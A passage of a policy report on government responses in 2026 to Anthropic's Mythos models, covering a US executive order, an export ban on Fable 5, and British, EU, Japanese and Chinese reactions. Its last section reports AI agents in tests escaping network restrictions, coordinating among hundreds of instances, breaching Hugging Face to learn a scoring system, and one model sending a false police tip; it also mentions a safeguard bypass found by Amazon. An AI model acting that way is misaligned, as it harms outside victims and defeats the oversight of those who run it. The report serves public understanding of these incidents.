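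Other parts of the text have older origins. CAISI was already testing Anthropic's models in 2025, and Frazier and the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball had proposed a period for the government to "kick the tires" of new models. This fits Kingdon's account of ready-made proposals. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also predate the order, but CAISI announced them four weeks after Anthropic's Mythos announcement, so they may have been part of the response to it.

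Several accounts based on interviews with officials attribute the order to Mythos, and hardly anyone disputes this. But the officials mostly spoke anonymously, and they rarely distinguished the model from the publicity about it. Ramkumar and colleagues come closest to making that distinction when they write that the White House briefing contributed to Vance's concern, but they don't rule out that news coverage did too.

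Anthropic's November 2025 report on Chinese hackers described real attacks and got a great deal of press coverage, yet the White House issued no order comparable to Executive Order 14409. Publicity from Anthropic was evidently not enough to prompt one. In April the company had a more capable model, had briefed senior officials in advance, and controlled access to something that agencies wanted. Any of these could account for the different result.

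GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities were close to those of Mythos, and OpenAI also consulted the administration before showing its most advanced cyber model, but officials paid less attention to who could use it. This suggests that factors besides capability and private briefings also affected how officials treated the two companies. Anthropic's more prominent announcement may explain the difference, but so may Mythos coming first or officials' existing distrust of Anthropic.

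Publicity also helped the order's opponents. Hassett's television interview gave them a phrase to attack, and the White House afterward had to keep denying that it wanted a licensing system. The draft's ban on licensing may reflect that pressure, although an administration this hostile to regulation might have included one anyway.

The evidence suggests that the model's abilities and the private briefings probably started the government's response and focused the order on cyber defence. The public announcement seems to have made it harder for the White House to avoid visible action, and to have brought in the agencies, legislators and activists who wanted a say. Without the announcement, the government would probably still have warned the banks and sought early access to such models, but it would have been less likely to plan a presidential signing ceremony within seven weeks.

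### Two readings of the change

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the order to Mythos but argues that concern about the model did "very little to change the overall approach of the administration". Model sharing remained voluntary, the main developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, and the order opened by praising the refusal to regulate. On this reading, the White House recognised that it had to be seen to act and chose a measure that companies would hardly notice.

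While the White House was still considering a formal review of new models, others saw a real shift. Axios wrote in early May of a "sea change" in Washington and Silicon Valley. Brad Carson, who is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-leads a political group that has received money from Anthropic, called the plans "a fundamental shift in how the federal government is thinking about its role". But the order the White House eventually signed did not include a formal review.

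CSIS therefore has the better reading of the text. But even a voluntary system is a change from the administration's position on 20 March, because the NSA now has a formal role in deciding which commercial models raise security concerns. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, is subtitled "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". A company that wants federal contracts, or a say in which partners receive its model, may find it hard to refuse to participate.

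The government's conduct changed more than its rules did. Before the order, officials persuaded Anthropic to limit access to Mythos without any public legal instrument. The order said that it must not be read as creating a licensing requirement. Ten days after Trump signed it, his administration placed two newer Anthropic models under export controls, which critics said amounted to licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

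### Carrying out the order

Trump's order set short deadlines, with the clearinghouse and CISA's directives due by 2 July and the classified test and voluntary framework due by 1 August. It provided no new money and made everything in it subject to funds Congress had already approved.

Staffing was a weakness. The order relies on the Tech Force, a federal programme launched in December 2025, to recruit more security specialists. Defense One (2026) reported that the programme had hired only 10 people by late May. The administration was also asking CISA to do more after the agency lost staff in 2025.

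CSIS was also concerned that the Treasury leads the clearinghouse when most of the government's cybersecurity expertise is elsewhere. The Treasury apparently has this role because Bessent had been so active since April and because the first fears were about banks. The order also gives the White House chief of staff a consulting role in the early-access system, through the national cyber director. CSIS worried that political judgement would outweigh technical judgement when officials decided which models to cover.

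By mid-June, Sacks was withdrawing from day-to-day work on AI policy and Sriram Krishnan, another architect of the hands-off approach, was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Influence was passing to a broader group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order had made Lutnick one of several officials to consult, but his department's control over exports gave him a power over Anthropic's models that the order had not given to anyone.

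## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers screened users' requests. If a request about cybersecurity looked risky, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

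Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, says he barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

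### Amazon's report and the government's reasons

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, reported finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

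Anthropic and the administration give different accounts of Friday, 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. David Sacks, still an informal adviser, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90 minutes had run out, so there was some time to negotiate. President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

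The publicly known evidence from Amazon looks modest. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said that a demonstration of the technique had revealed "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June the company disclosed that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. That was a significant omission from the first statement, because such code is more useful to an attacker than a list of flaws. But Anthropic also reported that all eight other models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

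These are the company's own tests. The best outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

The government has said little about its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view on 12 June, it is hard to see how its work could have justified the ban. But Anthropic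 does not date the tests, so CAISI may have formed the view later.

Officials also had worries that predated Fable 5. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the administration had approved 111 more organisations for access to Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 others. One of these additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked.

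Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that the Post relied on anonymous sources and that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman. The Post's story does make Amazon's tip look less decisive. But unlike the tip, it would explain why the ban covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use, and why it applied to foreigners.

### How the government could impose a ban

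The clause against licensing in Executive Order 14409 limited only that order, so the government kept its powers under other laws. These included Lutnick's authority over exports, which Congress granted in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the ban came before the order's own testing process could have started, so officials could not yet have used that process.

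Export law also let the government act quickly. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that no interagency review had taken place.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence use by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Yet the ban applied to people from every country, and the letter did not specify what military intelligence use the ban was meant to prevent. The letter also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

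Even if the models are controlled technology, using one may not count as an export. American rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably count as a release. But a Fable 5 user sends questions and gets answers without ever seeing the weights or the code. In 2016, the export control bureau said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

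The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will answer that foreign laboratories can train their own models on large numbers of Claude's answers, as Anthropic has complained they do. The essay calls this argument weak because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country already exempt programs in machine-readable form, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the original code from them. More conventionally, Commerce could have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

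Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the order's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

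Members of both parties criticized the process. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, including whether unrestricted models had the same capability, who had evaluated Fable 5, and what Anthropic would have to do to end the ban. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path, which the order calls voluntary.

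### The terms of the return

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that his final letter cited Anthropic's pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks" and its agreement to work with the government on standards for future models.

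The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for testing and research. It will also show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them, so the government should learn of the next case like the Chinese espionage campaign before the public does.

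None of these published terms deals with users' nationality, which the ban was about. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Officials most likely wanted better safeguards and more say over Anthropic's releases, and used export law because it was the strongest tool they had ready.

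### Customers and defenders

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but those users had had it for only three days, and the company's other models kept working. Businesses had a more awkward problem because some of their software called the new models automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to trace every such connection and check which foreign employees could use it.

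Security teams had more to lose from the order than other users. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). SBS Star's *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* reported that the ban affected Korean participants, including Samsung and the state internet security agency, about ten days after they joined. On 14 June, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked Lutnick to lift the ban because it had "taken the best models away from defenders", Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the ban shortened the limited time defenders had to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier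 AI.

The order probably did less immediate damage to patching than the executives implied. By late May, Glasswing had found far more flaws than maintainers could repair, so they would still have had flaws to fix during a pause of two or three weeks in the search. A longer ban, or one during a serious attack, could have done more damage.

The ban also changed OpenAI's plans. At the administration's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. The company said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

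### Did Anthropic's warnings make the ban more likely?

Yann LeCun blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", writing that "one reaps what one sows". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes him alongside Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer agreed that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature" but condemned the ban as an escalation.

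Officials' statements give some support to LeCun's view. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. Anthropic had done more than anyone to publicize that bar. In April, it had called the model too dangerous for general release. In June, it released a version to the public that was safe only if its safeguards held, so even a small gap in them could look like access to the dangerous model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close to the original Mythos Preview in British tests but was not placed under export controls.

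But the government had other reasons for alarm besides the warnings. Officials had their own briefings, and UK AISI had confirmed much of what Anthropic said about the model's skill at attacking networks. A private report from an investor set off the ban. The feud over the Pentagon contract may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, although Sacks denied a connection. The request to OpenAI also counts against LeCun's view, since OpenAI had emphasized its models' dangers much less and still had to limit a release.

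Amodei's latest warning, a 10 June essay calling for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties, came too late to have mattered much. If the Post is right, the NSA had been asking for controls since before Fable 5 came out.

The earlier warnings probably made the ban more likely, mainly by singling out Mythos as the model to worry about. They don't explain why officials acted on 12 June or gave the company so little time.

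### What other developers could conclude

Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the ban could discourage laboratories from being open with the government. An anonymous specialist in cyber law asked Bloomberg Government why a developer would volunteer for government tests if it thought the tests gave wrong results and could still lead to a ban.

Anthropic's cooperation before the launch did not protect it from the order. It had tested the safeguards with the US government and UK AISI, and a source close to the company said it had notified officials of the release several times without hearing an objection. No clearance procedure existed, so the think tank CEPA goes too far in describing the model as "cleared" by the government. Anthropic had also said at launch that some attempts to bypass the safeguards would probably succeed, but this did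 not make officials more tolerant of one that did.

Keeping quiet about its models' capabilities would not have helped Anthropic, because Amazon found the bypass by testing a product already on sale, and any customer or competitor could do the same and report it to the government. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. That account is self-serving, but it suggests a more useful step for developers than silence, which is to agree with officials beforehand on how serious a bypass must be before a model is taken offline.

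Anthropic has started drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. But the standard would not bind any government, and Lutnick could still send the same letter about a low-scoring bypass.

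## How governments outside the United States answered the Mythos warning

Governments around the world heard Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 at the same time, but few could check it. Britain had a testing institute with early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The European Union had a law on AI but no access to the model, Japan's largest banks had to wait for it, and Anthropic reportedly refused to give it to China. Several governments had little contact with Anthropic before they responded, so their cases show better than the American one what a public warning can do without a briefing.

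### Britain

British financial officials responded first. By 12 April, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury were in urgent talks with major banks and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times story cited by Reuters (2026). UK AISI published its test of the model on 13 April.

On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026). They named Mythos and cited UK AISI's finding that it was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model the institute had assessed. They also cited the institute's estimate that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously.

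Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain Cyber Essentials (a government-backed certificate for basic protections) and sign up for the NCSC's free alerts. They acknowledged that the government recommends the same measures against ordinary attacks. The only legislation they mentioned, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, was already before Parliament.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services on 21 April. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (2026), by Ofcom's infrastructure director, Natalie Black, said the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. She and the ministers were describing the same test. AISI had reported "continued improvement" on its puzzle-like tasks and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks, so her wording and the ministers'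 each have some support. Like the ministers, Black told companies to follow NCSC guidance, under security duties they already had.

The test made the ministers' warning more credible because they could cite a public body as well as Anthropic, but it seems to have had little influence on their advice. New Zealand's cybersecurity agency published its own high-level guidance, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), on 23 April. In Britain, UK AISI and the NCSC had already worked together on a post, *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, so officials had earlier work to draw on.

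Britain's banks responded through an existing committee, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). Its members include the chief executives of the country's eight largest banks and officials from the Treasury, the Bank of England, the FCA and the NCSC, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. The banks were therefore partly assessing themselves when the group declared the sector "prepared" on 22 April, a declaration reported in Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). By the next day, the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance were urging banks and insurers to strengthen their defences, as Davidson (2026) reported in *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk*.

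In a joint statement on 15 May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury said that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve. This claim goes further than UK AISI's published test, which did not compare the model directly with people. The statement on the FCA website tells firms to fix flaws faster and monitor their suppliers, but a note at the end says that it is "not intended to introduce new expectations". In *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Baker McKenzie still called the statement a clear signal of how the FCA would apply its existing rules.

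### The European Union and Germany

The European Commission first responded by welcoming Anthropic's decision to hold the model back, according to White in *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks*. Commission officials met the company on 15 April and planned further meetings, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*.

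National agencies knew even less. Politico asked officials from eight European cybersecurity agencies about Mythos, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Claudia Plattner, the BSI's head, said the talks had given her agency some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it.

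Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview made its warning striking, but it also weakened the Commission's claim to examine the model under the EU's AI Act. The Act puts duties on companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and Anthropic had given the model only to selected partners. EU guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when a company needs the model to provide a service in the EU. The Act also covers some cases in which people in the EU use an AI system's output. But the law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before release.

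The Commission could not enforce the relevant rules until 2 August, when it gained the power to demand access to models and to make developers reduce risks, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. In May, a spokesman said publicly that the Commission would obtain access to Mythos after that date if necessary, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

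The Decoder suggested that the EU's real weakness was technical. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and could pay above the usual government rates, while the Commission's AI Office had struggled to fill senior posts. This may explain why Anthropic went to the British first, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new cyber-capable model in May, when the AI Office had the same staffing problems.

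Pressure on Anthropic grew that month. Thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Officials who attended were calmer than the legislators. LaCasse reports that Despina Spanou of the Commission said the discussion was not "all about Mythos" and that existing EU security laws could protect many systems if countries applied them.

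Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. The EU lost this opportunity within days, when a US export order cut off foreigners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ENISA began testing only in September, five months after the announcement, and it tested a later model, Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

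The Commission has not said whether political pressure secured the access. Anthropic agreed in principle two months before the enforcement powers began, so the Commission cannot have used them to get that agreement. Its public threat to use them and the comparison with OpenAI may still have helped.

Britain's position got worse in the same weeks. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting UK AISI test it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic has not explained why. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. One missed test may not mean much, but it shows the weakness of voluntary access, because ministers could not require Anthropic to allow the test. ENISA didn't get Mythos 5.1 either. Techzine reported that the European Commission now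 plans a common procedure for access to advanced models and a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan's response also began with finance. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party held an emergency meeting on 20 April, according to Digital Today. Two days later, Satsuki Katayama, the minister for both finance and financial services, confirmed that she was calling in the heads of the financial system. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), she wanted to exchange views and discuss what had happened in the United States, and did not expect to reach firm conclusions.

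The governor of the Bank of Japan, the chief executive of the stock exchange group and the heads of the three "megabanks", MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, attended the meeting on 24 April. Jiji Press' *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos* reported that they agreed to set up a working group. By its first meeting, planned for 14 May, the group had 36 members, including the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to teiss' *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*.

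On 12 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met officials of Japan's three megabanks in Tokyo. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that the American side indicated it would look favourably on giving them Mythos. FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic's restricted AI cybersecurity model* reported that the banks had since secured access, and that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told her ministers, also on 12 May, to strengthen defences against AI-driven attacks. Access to a private company's product had become a matter for Japan to raise with the US government, which was still in a legal fight with that company.

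Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued an advisory on the risks of frontier models, and European supervisors were recommending it to banks by early July.

### Why financial regulators moved early

Financial regulators may have responded early because they already had the powers they needed. Banks run on old and complicated software, and a failure at one can spread to others. Supervisors in many countries can demand proof that a bank would withstand a cyberattack, so they did not have to wait for a new law.

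The European Central Bank (ECB) fits this explanation well. On 13 May, Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervisory board, called Mythos a "game-changer" in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), an interview mostly about other topics. He told banks to treat even minor flaws as urgent, because the model could combine several of them into a serious attack. On 7 July, his colleague Claudia Buch sent the chief executives of the euro area's major banks a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), telling them to submit action plans by 31 October. The plans had to cover faster patching, better monitoring and supplier risks, and to set deadlines and assign responsibilities.

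Buch's letter is based on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law from 2022 that binds banks directly. She did not name Mythos and wrote that the threat was not "tied to any single tool". The ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on banks' technology from September to February so that banks could concentrate on this work. Buch made the firmest demand of any response described here, but she added no new rule. The ECB (2026) told a member of the European Parliament in June that cyber resilience had been among its priorities since 2020.

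Ofcom's letter of 21 April supports the same explanation. Ofcom does not supervise banks, but it has powers over the security of essential services and used them within two weeks of the announcement. This suggests that the powers mattered more than anything specific to banking.

But regulators' powers alone do not explain the timing. The ECB had DORA from the start but took three months to demand plans, while British authorities were in talks within five days. In May, according to American Banker's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, no US financial regulator had issued comparable guidance, although US regulators also have extensive powers over banks.

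The other explanation is that regulators heard about the danger from the first firms with access to Mythos. JPMorganChase was a launch partner of Project Glasswing, and Wall Street banks were testing the model by 13 April, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). If this contact prompted regulators to act, those whose own banks had the model should have acted first.

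Officials outside the United States mostly acted before their banks had access to Mythos. British officials were in talks at least four days before Anthropic said it would soon release the model to British financial institutions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that plan. Katayama called in the megabanks nearly three weeks before Bessent discussed access with them. Euro area banks still had no access in July, as Canepa reported for Reuters, and Elderson argued that this made action "even more critical". He also said that the changing priorities of banks with Mythos might provide useful insights, so firms may have passed on some information.

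Contact between regulators explains more. The US Treasury and Federal Reserve led Washington's early response, and Bloomberg had reported their meeting with bank chiefs two days before news of the British talks. The two bodies' counterparts abroad are finance ministries and central banks, which already meet regularly. Katayama cited the American discussions and talks among European finance ministers, and said Greece's finance minister had raised the issue with her directly. The governor of the Bank of England asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

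Existing powers probably explain what financial regulators could ask for, and these contacts help explain why they asked so soon. The evidence that the contacts affected the timing is weaker and consists mainly of Katayama's remarks and the order of events.

### China and the May summit

China had more reason than most countries to worry about Mythos, because American companies and agencies might be able to use it and Chinese ones could not. Anthropic refused in April to give Beijing access, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*.

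President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Two US officials told Reuters that he would put AI at the forefront of the talks for the first time, but that they did not expect substantial commitments. In the same report, Chen cited analysts who thought Mythos had increased the pressure on both governments to talk. According to a commentary from Fudan University, China's foreign ministry would say only, before the visit, that the two sides were discussing arrangements.

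On 19 May, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. In his statement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention Mythos or cyberattacks. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*, he was confirming earlier remarks by Bessent, who had also summoned the American bankers.

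The warning may well have moved AI up the American agenda, but the evidence is the opinion of outside analysts. According to the Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI* (2026), the American and Chinese governments' talks on AI dated back to a presidential meeting in November 2023, and TIME reported that the Beijing summit was mainly about trade. Nothing in the Chinese statement shows that Mythos influenced Beijing's decision.

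Chinese state media were more direct by late August, when further talks were planned before Xi's September visit to the United States. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster criticised Anthropic. Before any "substantive" discussions, the account demanded proof that American AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

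### Comparing the responses

| Government or body | Access to Mythos | Independent test | First official act | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK AISI, early; not Mythos 5.1 before release | Published 13 April | Financial authorities' talks with banks and the NCSC, by 12 April | No; later letters relied on existing duties |
| European Commission and ENISA | Offered by 1 June; testing Mythos 5 in September | Began in September | Welcomed the restricted release in April; met Anthropic on 15 April | No |
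| European Central Bank | None for euro area banks as of July | None reported | Public call for faster patching, 13 May | No; the July demand for action plans relied on binding law |
| Germany (BSI) | None in April | None in April | Talks with Anthropic, by mid-April | No |
| Japan | Megabanks, from May | None reported | Meeting of financial authorities and banks, 24 April | No |
| Singapore | Not reported | None reported | Advisory, by 7 July | No |
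| China | Reportedly refused in April | None reported | Agreement to hold AI talks with the US, May; no official link to Mythos | No |

Access to the model explains who could check the claims but not who responded. Japan and the ECB acted without access, and even Britain, which had both access and test results, first advised ordinary precautions. Existing law better explains how firm the responses were, because officials made their most specific demands where companies already had binding duties.

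It is harder to say why Anthropic gave Britain access in April and the EU only an offer of access in June. Plausible reasons include the British institute's technical staff, its earlier work with the company, uncertainty about EU law, and the US government's influence over who received the model.

Most European cybersecurity agencies had barely spoken to Anthropic, but publicity was enough to bring Mythos to the attention of European ministers and legislators within weeks. Much of that publicity came from reports that the US Treasury and Federal Reserve were alarmed, so even these governments were not reacting to Anthropic's warning alone.

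## The agent break-ins of summer 2026: incidents compared with announcements

In April, Anthropic warned about what people could do with a model like Claude Mythos Preview. From July 2026, AI companies disclosed that their own models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during testing, without anyone asking them to. These reports came closer to focusing events than the April warning had, because the break-ins had victims. If officials respond mainly to proof of harm, the break-ins should have led to faster, more binding or more precise measures than the announcements did.

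### Who disclosed what, and when

The best-documented case is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got around the internet restrictions on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

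Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day and went public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

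OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. Its agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal server since May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber test and allowed it to continue. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the server. OpenAI took it offline, made some fixes and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

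Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. According to the summary in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring system worked. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen.

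Other companies then disclosed break-ins of their own. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The announcement came at least three months after the earliest test. In October, Anthropic models tried to access government sites, and one sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

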